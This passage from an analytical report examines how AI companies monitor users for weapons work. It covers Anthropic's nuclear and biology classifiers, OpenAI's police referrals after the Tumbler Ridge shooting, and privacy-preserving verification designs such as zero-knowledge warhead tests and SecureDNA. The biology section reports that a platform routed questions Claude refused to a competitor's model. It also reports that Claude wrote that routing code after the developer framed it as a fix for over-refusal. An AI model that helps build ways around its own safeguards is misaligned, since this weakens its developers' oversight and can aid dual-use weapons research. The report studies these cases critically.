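The best-documented classifier looks for work on nuclear weapons. Anthropic built it in 2025 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. Neither could share everything with the other because some of the NNSA's information was classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. After testing Claude for a year, NNSA staff gave the company a list of warning signs they were allowed to share. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to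 FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful test prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly. The prompts it missed were therefore 5.2 per cent of the harmful ones and 3.8 per cent of the whole set, so nearly three-quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful (3.8 / 5.2 = 0.73). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a false positive rate of nearly 4 per cent could plausibly flag none of them. Almost every real conversation about nuclear physics is harmless, so even at a far lower rate, most flags would be false alarms.

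The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic began running it on part of its traffic. Events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had more context than the classifier, so it correctly identified these as discussions of the news.

Anthropic describes only one successful detection, of its own testers, who were sending suspicious prompts without knowing the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the invented prompts, but unlike a real plotter, the testers were trying to look suspicious.

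Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the project "security theater". She argues that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. That is a fair objection to using it to block answers. Even without such access, the classifier could still be useful as an alarm, because it would reveal that somebody was trying to build a bomb.

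### Five biology cases

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of scientists using Claude, or trying to, for research that could support biological weapons. The users had evaded controls meant to keep out people in countries where the company does not offer its service. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had published evidence of this kind before. Anthropic has restricted a wide range of dual-use biology questions on its more capable models since releasing them.

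| Research | How the user reached Claude | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread, in ways that could make it more harmful | A platform serving dozens of life scientists | Blocked the requests |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A rented American server and an anonymous email address | Kept the work off all but the weakest models |
| How viruses of the smallpox family evade immunity | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
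| Animal venoms, for painkillers and other drugs | From a region that Anthropic does not serve | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigned toxins, for a national research programme | From a region that Anthropic does not serve | Mostly allowed it |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that hid its users' locations and sent questions to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Claude had written much of the code that diverted the biology questions, because the developer presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic closed the accounts and informed governments and the other AI companies affected, but the operator was back within days.

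The amount of help varied. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic judged that the weak models had given mainly clerical help. In the smallpox-family case, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and experimental design. Anthropic thinks the five cases show that states of concern are doing dual-use research and that their scientists routinely get round the company's controls, but it does not regard the cases as a sign that an attack is imminent.

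Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions". Although the search covered only users chosen for their links to particular states, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not say how many of the others were worrying.

### Why the scientists' intent stayed unclear

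Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. The same experiment can contribute to a vaccine or a weapon, and somebody hiding a weapons project will describe it as medicine. The scientists working on such a project may not know its purpose. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so their honest answers would have misled an investigator.

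The clues are also ambiguous. The toxin researcher told Claude to describe the toxins and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports, which may have been meant to conceal a weapons project or just to keep unpublished results from rivals. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, found it concerning that a military institute planned the chikungunya work, but told the *New York Times*, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

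Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the evidence was even weaker than it looked. All the pathogens in the cases are public health threats in some part of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military institutes also have defensive reasons to study disease, and the American armed forces do so to protect their troops. To connect a project to a weapons programme, he would want to know about the scientist's publications, the funding, the institution's affiliations and any other sign that the country had such a programme. The false accounts might indicate a wish for secrecy, which can be a warning sign, but they might equally come from scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers and could not get them legally.

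Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who read Anthropic's report before it came out, reached almost the opposite conclusion. Volz quotes him as calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" drawing on AI. His description goes well beyond what Anthropic claimed. Weber may know something about the countries involved, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic withheld the countries' names, partly to protect the scientists. Koblentz's reading is sounder on the published evidence.

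Anthropic could still justify closing the venom and toxin researchers' accounts without knowing what they intended, because its stated reason was that they had used Claude from places where it is not available. The same rule would have excluded a scientist working on a cure in one of those countries.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* praises Anthropic for publishing real cases in a debate that usually depends on hypothetical ones. The cases are useful for that reason, but Anthropic chose them as its most notable examples, so they are weak evidence of how common weapons work is.

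### Trusted users and blocked scientists

Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical biology, so it cannot prevent the bad uses while allowing the good ones. Anthropic thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through trusted-user programmes, in which a company checks who users are and where they work before giving them access, and keeps records to detect misuse later. Weber also wants to restrict these tools to trusted researchers.

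Such a programme would screen customers as DNA suppliers do, and would likewise favour established laboratories. The company would have less need to investigate strangers who ask about viruses, because it would refuse them the most dangerous help anyway. Scientists would lose their anonymity, but they would know about the monitoring and agree to it. But these checks would almost certainly have cleared Bruce Ivins.

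Restrictions already affect people with no link to weapons. According to point.free's blog post *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, SpliceCraft, a program for designing the small rings of DNA that laboratories use in cloning, can no longer use a leading AI model. Another blog post, cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, argues that imagined catastrophes are a poor basis for limits, and that because of Chinese models, regulation would only delay access to frontier capabilities, by less than a year.

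If that estimate is right, the limits might still be worthwhile, since a year's delay could give vaccine developers and DNA suppliers time to prepare. But nobody can weigh the delay against the harm to science without knowing how many legitimate requests the classifiers block, and the companies do not seem to publish that number for biology.

### What providers cannot see

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs. Hospitals, law firms and drug companies have good reasons to want this arrangement. A classifier can still check a message as it passes through, but an investigator who becomes suspicious a week later cannot go back and read it. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide what its users were asking. After the ban, its users kept reaching Claude through other companies with the same arrangement.

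Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for advanced biology. Retention would leave innocent laboratories' confidential work on a company's servers, where a hacker might steal it or a government demand it. Analysing usage without anyone reading individual conversations could reduce that risk.

Open-weight models are even harder to monitor. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model privately. No provider sees the messages or has an account to close. Anthropic had this problem with a subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system covered about 25 million SIM cards and did not check for legal authorisation. Anthropic banned the subscriber, which ended the design work, but the ban did not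 stop the surveillance because the finished system ran on local models.

Plotters with enough skill and money can therefore avoid monitoring, while ordinary users remain under it. That weakens the case for monitoring but doesn't eliminate it. The people who need the most help with biology may also be the least able to run their own model, and if open models are some months behind the strongest ones, plotters who use them get less help. The chikungunya platform shows that it is easier to send whatever a strict company refuses to a more permissive one, so careful monitoring by one company achieves much less when its competitors don't do the same.

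### Tumbler Ridge

The police referrals that AI companies have described publicly concern threats to particular people, not weapons of mass destruction, but they are still the best evidence of how companies decide whether a conversation is serious enough to report.

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Six of the victims were under 14, according to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its software flagged conversations about gun violence. CP24 (2026) reports that staff considered telling the police and decided against it. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm that sues technology companies, cites a *Wall Street Journal* story reporting that about a dozen employees had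 reviewed the account and some wanted to call the Canadian police.

OpenAI later told Canada's AI minister that its staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral to the police. The shooter also got around the ban by opening another ChatGPT account. After the shooting, the company overhauled its procedures and said that if it found the June 2025 account today, it would refer it to the police (*Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*).

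OpenAI's April 2026 policy still requires an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but staff may now find such a risk even if the user has not discussed a target, a method and a time. Experts in mental health and behaviour advise on difficult cases.

The decision not to call the police looks terrible in hindsight, and some staff thought it was wrong at the time. But OpenAI has not said how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. Because attackers are rare, a rule strict enough to catch this attacker might have sent the police to many harmless people, including people writing fiction or in distress. No one can know what the police would have done with a report made more than seven months before the attack.

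The case damaged OpenAI's relations with Canadian officials, who complained that the company had done too little with what it saw. Federal ministers called a meeting with its executives "disappointing". In September British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to hand over the killer's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). When a company reads users' messages to protect the public but resists showing officials what it found, people have to trust both its monitoring and its account of the results.

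### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so the company reported fewer than one in a million of them.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes the two news stories OpenAI offered as support. One concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, and the other a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty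 and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies.

Those dates put the start of the farmer's detention around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter its figure covers. The lawyer's objection is also important because a remark can look very different depending on whether the user raised the subject or was responding to the model, and a court needs both sides of the conversation to tell which happened.

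Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not break the total down by outcome or place, or give a figure for an earlier quarter. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge or how many were mistaken. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing either number. It is also introducing milder measures, such as automatically ending a chat when a user fixates on hurting someone.

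OpenAI did not say whether any of the 200 cases involved chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its threshold requires imminent harm, so few such cases would meet it. Someone who spends two years learning to grow a dangerous germ might not pose an imminent risk until very near the end. Anthropic describes sharing information with governments and other companies in its weapons cases, which is closer to passing on intelligence than to reporting an emergency to the police. Anthropic says it would probably report an openly malicious user to the authorities, but has not published a count of such reports.

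### When governments ask for the data

Governments also ask AI companies for information about people they already suspect. The figures for late 2025 come from an OpenAI report, and those for early 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as names and payments | 224 | 620 |
| Content of conversations | 75 | 146 |
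| Emergencies | 10 | 28 |

The total rose about 2.6-fold, from 309 to 794, perhaps because investigators have learned to ask, because more people use ChatGPT, or both. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the requests for account details, 62 of those for content, and one of the ten emergency requests. Its policy is to disclose data to governments only under valid legal process, such as a search warrant for content, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

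The table leaves out American national security requests, which the law allows companies to report only in broad ranges. OpenAI received 0 to 249 of these in the second half of 2025, affecting 0 to 249 accounts. They would include any Section 702 orders, so OpenAI's users were at most a tiny part of that programme.

At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI would make more than 400 referrals in half a year, nearly three times the number of government requests for content it received in the first half of 2026. It may now volunteer information about users more often than governments demand to read their conversations. The company makes these voluntary referrals on its own judgment, without the prior approval from a judge that a search warrant requires.

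### Who makes the rules

Gounder points out that American law did not require Anthropic to build the classifier that caught the chikungunya request or to publish its findings. She quotes Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who credited the company but worried that its efforts were voluntary and that no federal policy requires developers to assess their models for such risks. Representative Greg Casar told Common Dreams that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

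American law does require online services to report child sexual abuse material that they know about, though not to search for it, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Software can match many of these images against known ones, and possessing them is illegal whatever the owner's purpose, but neither is true of a question about a toxin. If Congress punished companies for failing to report suspected weapons work, the companies would probably report thousands of biologists to protect themselves. A law requiring companies to scan for such work might also make the scanning a government search, as could happen with compulsory DNA screening.

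Laws in California and the EU partly cover when AI companies must report dangers to the authorities. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but these are mainly cases where a model causes serious harm or escapes control, rather than cases where a user looks suspicious. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, but how this applies to private chats with an AI model is less clear.

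Canada may go further after Tumbler Ridge. British Columbia has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that somebody is accountable for what AI does, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether he meant a measure his party had already proposed. A good reporting law would have to define the danger narrowly, let a company wait to report until a person had reviewed the case, and limit what police could do with the names of people they cleared.

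For now, users also have little protection against mistakes. OpenAI lets people appeal a ban, but it decides the appeals itself, and its policy describes no way to contest a referral. The Brazilian farmer at least has a lawyer and can challenge the evidence in court. A virologist who loses access to an AI model in the middle of a project may never learn what caused the suspicion, and no independent body reviews the decision.

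## Technical designs that verify without exposing private data

Monitoring usually reveals far more than the watcher needs to know. An AI company checking whether a user is working on a weapon may read months of that person's other conversations. Some engineers think much of this exposure is avoidable and are designing systems that reveal only one fact, such as whether a DNA order contains part of a listed virus.

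### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this aim "structured transparency". A system has structured transparency if it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can learn what, when they can learn it and how they can use it. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it.

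Ordinary checks reveal more than this, partly because facts come bundled together. A driving licence that proves your age also shows your name and address. Once somebody has copied those details, it is hard to control what they do with them. An overseer could watch for misuse, but would then see everything too and would also need oversight.

Trask and colleagues divide a solution into five parts, which they illustrate with a letter. The envelope stops the postal service from reading it (input privacy), and the writer leaves out anything the recipient should not be able to infer (output privacy). A signature shows who wrote it (input verification), and a wax seal shows that nobody has altered it (output verification). Flow governance determines who has the power to change the arrangement, and they compare it to a safe that only the recipient can open.

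### Proving that a warhead is real

Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow have counted missiles and bombers more than the warheads themselves. The last of these treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, which left no legally binding limits on the two countries' strategic weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). If a future treaty required the two countries to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that each one was real, because a state could dismantle a dummy and hide the weapon. But the radiation measurements that would confirm this could also reveal the warhead's design and help other countries build a bomb.

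The older solution is an "information barrier", a computer that measures the warhead and shows the inspector only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that neither side can easily trust it, because the host country has to be sure that the machine leaks nothing and the inspector has to be sure that the host has not rigged the light. They proposed adapting the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They published the full scheme in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

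Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with two cups. Alice wants to show Bob that both contain the same number of marbles, N, without revealing N. She empties each cup into a bucket that she says already holds 100 − N marbles. If Bob counts 100 in each bucket, the cups match, but he has not learned N.

In a warhead inspection, neutrons take the place of the marbles. The host shines a neutron beam through the object, and a set of detectors behind it counts the neutrons that get through. Suppose each detector would count 100 if nothing were in the way. The host secretly preloads each detector with a count equal to the number of neutrons a genuine warhead would block from reaching it.

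| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret preload | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Genuine warhead adds | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| **Inspector sees** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
| Dummy adds | 50 | 60 | 45 |
| **Inspector sees** | **120** | **100** | **100** |

A warhead of another design might add 20, 80 and 10, but the host would preload its detectors with 80, 20 and 90, so the totals would again be 100. Every genuine warhead therefore gives the result that an empty beam would give, and the inspector learns nothing about its design. (Real counts vary at random, but the variation is also what an empty beam would produce.)

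The host could still cheat by preloading 50, 40 and 55 to suit the dummy. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a reference warhead that she accepts as genuine, perhaps one from a deployed missile of her choice. She decides at the last moment which set of detectors goes with which object. If the host has prepared one honest set and one dishonest one, she has a 50 per cent chance of mismatching them, which would make the totals wrong for both objects. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put her confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

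### From metal cubes to uranium

The first physical test used no nuclear material. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, arranged cubes of aluminium and steel under a metal hood at a laboratory in Princeton. Their detectors were seven tubes of gel in which neutrons turn tiny droplets into bubbles, so they had no electronics to tamper with. Each tube was supposed to finish with about 1,200 bubbles.

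An arrangement identical to the reference passed, and three altered ones clearly failed. A fourth, with one steel cube replaced by an aluminium one, was harder to detect. A genuine object would give a result at least that odd about once in 77 tests, so the team suggested a stricter criterion or repeated testing for changes this small. They tested only one angle and one neutron energy.

In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) used a foil of highly enriched uranium to represent a genuine weapon part and a plate of depleted uranium to represent a fake. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of particular energies, and slower neutrons arrive later. The team therefore counted neutrons in only two short periods after each pulse, one when the arriving neutrons had energies that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one when they did not.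 The ratio between the two counts was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The counting circuit consists of about 500 ordinary components and no computer chips. All the components are large enough for either side to X-ray or take apart, and the raw signal passes through only 15 of them. A second piece of uranium, whose thickness the host keeps secret, disguises how much uranium the object contains. Engel and Danagoulian (2019) concede in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* that this kind of disguise is weaker than zero knowledge, because it protects most of the useful information but not necessarily all.

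Small amounts of information leaked by each measurement can add up. In *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) simulated part of a related scheme in which each measurement produces a single number. They could roughly reconstruct simple layered spheres from 1,030 of these measurements. Their simulation left out the disguise, but it suggests that a treaty should limit how many measurements inspectors take.

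Kowitt and colleagues compared two extremes of enrichment, which is an easy case. Real weapons also have more complicated shapes. They also note that no state has tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state.

### What a warhead test takes on trust

The biggest assumption is that the reference warhead is genuine. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia National Laboratories review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, points out that if the host presents only identical empty containers, they will all match. Inspectors must therefore authenticate one warhead by some other means and keep track of it between visits.

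An honest host also takes a risk, because a failed test can reveal secrets. If the neutron beam never came on, the inspector in the example above would read 70, 40 and 55, and could subtract each from 100 to learn how the warhead absorbs neutrons, which the scheme is meant to keep secret.

Marleau and colleagues also found that a zero-knowledge proof does not provide all the evidence an arms treaty needs. In cryptography, the proof convinces only the person who chose the challenges, since anyone else might suspect the two sides of inventing the results together. Other countries and the public in both the host's and the inspector's countries are not present for the inspection, so they will want evidence that the two sides did not collude.

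### Screening DNA without reading it

In ordinary DNA screening, a customer's sequence may go to an outside screening company. SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss foundation, can check an order without revealing the order to the screener or the full list of dangerous sequences to the customer. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) describes how the system does this.

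The DNA supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and scrambles each one. Identical pieces always give identical results, so the screener can compare the results with a list of hazards scrambled in the same way. The results also depend on a secret key, which neither the supplier nor the screener holds. Otherwise, somebody could scramble every likely piece and look for matches.

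The supplier needs the server to apply its secret key to the order without revealing the order to the server. Suppose the number 7 represents a piece of DNA and the key is 3. The supplier picks a random number, 5, and sends the server 7 × 5 = 35. The server multiplies this by its key and returns 105. The supplier divides by 5 and gets 21, which is 7 × 3, and the screener looks for 21 on its list. The server handles only 35 and 105. In this toy version the supplier could find the key by dividing 21 by 7, but the real system uses arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to do that.

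The designers also split the key among several servers. With five servers, for example, any three could do the calculation together, and a thief would have to break into three at about the same time. The servers limit the number of queries, which makes it impractical to discover the list by trial and error.

Baum and colleagues ran the system on 67 million letters of DNA from real orders in the United States, Europe and China. It would have refused 0.41 per cent of the genes. Every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, so they found no random false alarms. But this result concerns only the sequences. If the customers were all legitimate scientists, as they may have been, every refusal was a false positive from their point of view.

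SecureDNA has no information about the purpose of an order, so a laboratory's biosafety officer can approve particular pathogens in advance, and scientists attach an electronic token to their orders. When a token unlocks a dangerous sequence, the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal department. The screener learns less than it would in ordinary screening, although the supplier still has to see the sequence and the scientist's employer may learn more.

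Customers also have to trust the foundation, which creates the key, issues the certificates behind the tokens and releases the software. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) report that they had to work out parts of the system from its code because the written descriptions were so incomplete. They found a weakness in how the system's parts identify one another, which the developers fixed in a later version. The developers also told them that security depends partly on monitoring left out of the published account.

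### Reports from AI chips

Companies train the most capable AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few firms can make. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses features that would let chip owners prove where their chips are or how much computing the chips have done. Governments might use these features to check compliance with an agreement on dangerous AI, including models that could help people make biological weapons. The link to weapons detection is indirect, because the chips would provide information about a model's development, not about anyone who misuses it.

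A trusted server could check a chip's location by sending it a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and return. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that takes a hundredth of a second must come from within 1,500 km of the server. Several servers in different places could narrow down the location. The exchange would reveal nothing about what the chip was computing.

A tamper-resistant meter could report the size of a training run. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 12 days. Signed meter readings could prove whether a company had passed the threshold, without revealing the model or its training data.

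Much of this has not been built yet. O'Gara and colleagues drew on a workshop of specialists, who did not resolve how to stop a government from tampering with chips it can physically access. If location checks need new chips, development would probably take at least two years, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and each side would have to trust that nobody had built in a back door. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) asks how designers can stop secure chip hardware from enabling unnecessarily broad surveillance.

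American law may require location checks before then. In mid-November 2026, the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China, was being considered for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that representatives of Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

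The bill might not lead to any tracking by the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, but periodic visits to the buyer's premises would meet the requirement.

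The SAFE AI Act, another proposal in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies instead of relying on chips. It was still a discussion draft in early December, with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Evaluators could ask questions that the chip designers hadn't thought of, but they might also see a company's trade secrets, so somebody would have to oversee them.

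### Summaries of AI conversations

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use its Claude models without having staff read millions of conversations. *Clio* (2024) compares the system to Google Trends, which shows what the public is searching for but not who searched. An AI model first notes what the user asked for in each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar requests and discards small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. A model then summarises each remaining group, and another grades the summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

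Anthropic has used Clio on real conversations at large scale, so it is much further along than the warhead tests or the chip meters. But its privacy depends on AI models reliably removing personal details, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information can leak from its summaries. The conversations remain on Anthropic's servers, so users still have to trust the company with them. Some people may mind less if a program reads their messages than if a person does, which surveys could test.

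Clio's privacy rules also make it a poor detector of weapons plots. One person trying to grow anthrax will fall below the minimum group size of 50, and lowering that minimum enough to find him would expose many other people with unusual interests. A system like Clio could be more useful for checking Anthropic's own conduct. For example, it might supply the missing figure for how many ordinary biology questions the weapons classifiers block.

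### Whether the trade-off disappears

Trask and colleagues argue that the conflict between using information and protecting it is less fundamental than it looks, and for some questions they are right. If encrypted DNA screening catches the same sequences as ordinary screening, it protects customers' privacy without making the public less safe. Baum and colleagues estimate that even a very large supplier would need to spend only about $4,000 a year on rented computing.

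These designs work only if investigators can state the question exactly in advance. A computer can check whether a sequence is on a list, and a neutron beam can show whether two objects match. Nobody can write a comparable test for whether a grant application for virus research conceals a weapons project. To judge that, an investigator needs the context that these designs hide.

Even a perfect design does not settle who decides which hazards are on the list. SecureDNA's developers want scientists to be able to add a newly discovered threat without revealing it to the screener or the key servers. That makes sense for a dangerous virus, but it also means that the servers' operators could not object if a government added genes for making an illegal drug. In the 2024 version, every hazard was already public, so a refused customer could find out what had matched. Customers could not do this with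 secret entries.

In 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos bound for its cloud storage with a scrambled list of known child abuse images. The company would learn nothing about an account until that account had about 30 matches. Critics objected that governments could press Apple to add other images to the list, which users could not read. Apple promised to refuse, but abandoned the plan the following year. The loudest critics were security experts and campaigners, so the episode is better evidence of their distrust than of the wider public's.

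Cryptography also does not restrict what happens after an alarm. For example, encrypting a DNA search would not limit what the FBI may do with a flagged customer's name.

The rules may also change after people have accepted the system. Baum and colleagues suggest storing scrambled records of past orders, so that after a catastrophe trusted parties could release the keys and search for hazards that were unknown when the orders were placed. This could help to find a mass murderer, but it would also mean keeping a permanent archive of what had been a single check. O'Gara and colleagues want chip features to be flexible so that governments can choose how to use them later, and one of the features they describe would stop a chip from working without a licence. They warn that such mechanisms could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities if governments introduced them carelessly.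 Kowitt and colleagues' circuit is much safer against such changes, because nobody can make it measure something else without physically altering it. They count this as a drawback, but it protects the people under inspection from function creep.

Proponents can answer much of this criticism. Trask and colleagues don't claim that the technology settles what is fair, and they write that one must always ask "ideal for whom?" They want it to work alongside law, and they argue that it can make institutions easier to control. Designers can divide a key among several organisations so that no government or company can read the data alone. An auditor could also check that a system follows its rules without seeing private information. Such an audit of SecureDNA might confirm that every secret entry belongs to a category approved by law, though somebody would first have to define the categories and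 build the test.

Most people could not follow that audit and would have to trust the experts, as they do with aircraft and medicines. This is reasonable when independent experts can look for faults and have no reason to hide them. SecureDNA partly meets this standard, because Sherman and colleagues could study its published code, but the system had been running for about three years when their analysis appeared. Governments can employ their own cryptographers. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype for exchanging stockpile data that combines scrambling methods, including a Russian standard, so that neither side has to rely entirely on the other's. Citizens who doubt their own government have no such safeguard unless universities, courts or campaign groups can examine the system for them.

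Better privacy protections could also lead to more monitoring. A parliament that would never let officials read everyone's messages might agree to an encrypted search of them, since officials would see only the matches. Each search would be less intrusive, but many more people would be under surveillance, and encryption would not reduce false positives.

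## Surveys, citizens' panels and survey experiments on surveillance

*UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025) found that people had no strong preference between a program scanning their messages and a member of staff reading them. The study, run by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, was the first to compare the two in national security work. It concludes that the public does not regard automated processing as inherently less intrusive. Oswald said at the launch that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if nobody looks at it afterwards. An agency or an AI company should therefore not expect people to object much less when software processes their data instead of staff.

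### What British adults accept, and for what purpose

Savanta's *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025) reports an online survey of 3,035 UK adults, conducted between 31 October and 25 November 2024. Savanta, a polling company, weighted the answers by age, gender, ethnicity, region and occupation to match the population, and separately interviewed another 519 people aged 18 to 24. A panel of 33 citizens also discussed the subject. The published results concern terrorism, spying and crime in general, so they are indirect evidence about attitudes to weapons detection.

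Support depended heavily on what an agency wanted the data for. These figures come from the institute's press release, which EuropaWire reproduced in *Public Opinion Divided on National Security Data Processing* (2025).

| Purpose of using personal data | Support |
|---|---|
| Investigating terrorism and serious crime | 79% |
| Detecting foreign spies | 75% |
| Investigating a crime that the person is suspected of | 69% |
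| Informing the agencies' long-term strategy | 52% |
| Developing automated tools to predict behaviour | 42% |
| Sharing it with commercial organisations | 28% |

The 42 per cent figure matters most for the systems in earlier sections, because a filter that looks for unknown plotters predicts behaviour and must be trained on people's data. Another 28 per cent opposed this use, which leaves about 30 per cent with no clear view. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* reports that only one in ten supported predictive tools, which does not match the institute's figure. Apparently, many people who would let an agency use personal data to catch a terrorist would not let it use the same data to build software that looks for unknown plotters.

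The researchers also asked about particular kinds of data, from public social media posts to private messages and medical records. For every kind, more than 20 per cent of respondents (equivalent to over ten million British adults) opposed processing by national security agencies, and more than 25 per cent opposed processing by the police. Among 18- to 34-year-olds, 49 per cent supported the agencies' processing of public posts, compared with 61 per cent of people aged 55 and over. Among adults the researchers classed as vulnerable, 52 per cent supported it, compared with 62 per cent of other adults.

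Powell and colleagues found that people cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about intrusion. This suggests that a high rate of false alarms could reduce public support for a programme even if it kept every innocent person's messages confidential.

### What happened when the panel learned more

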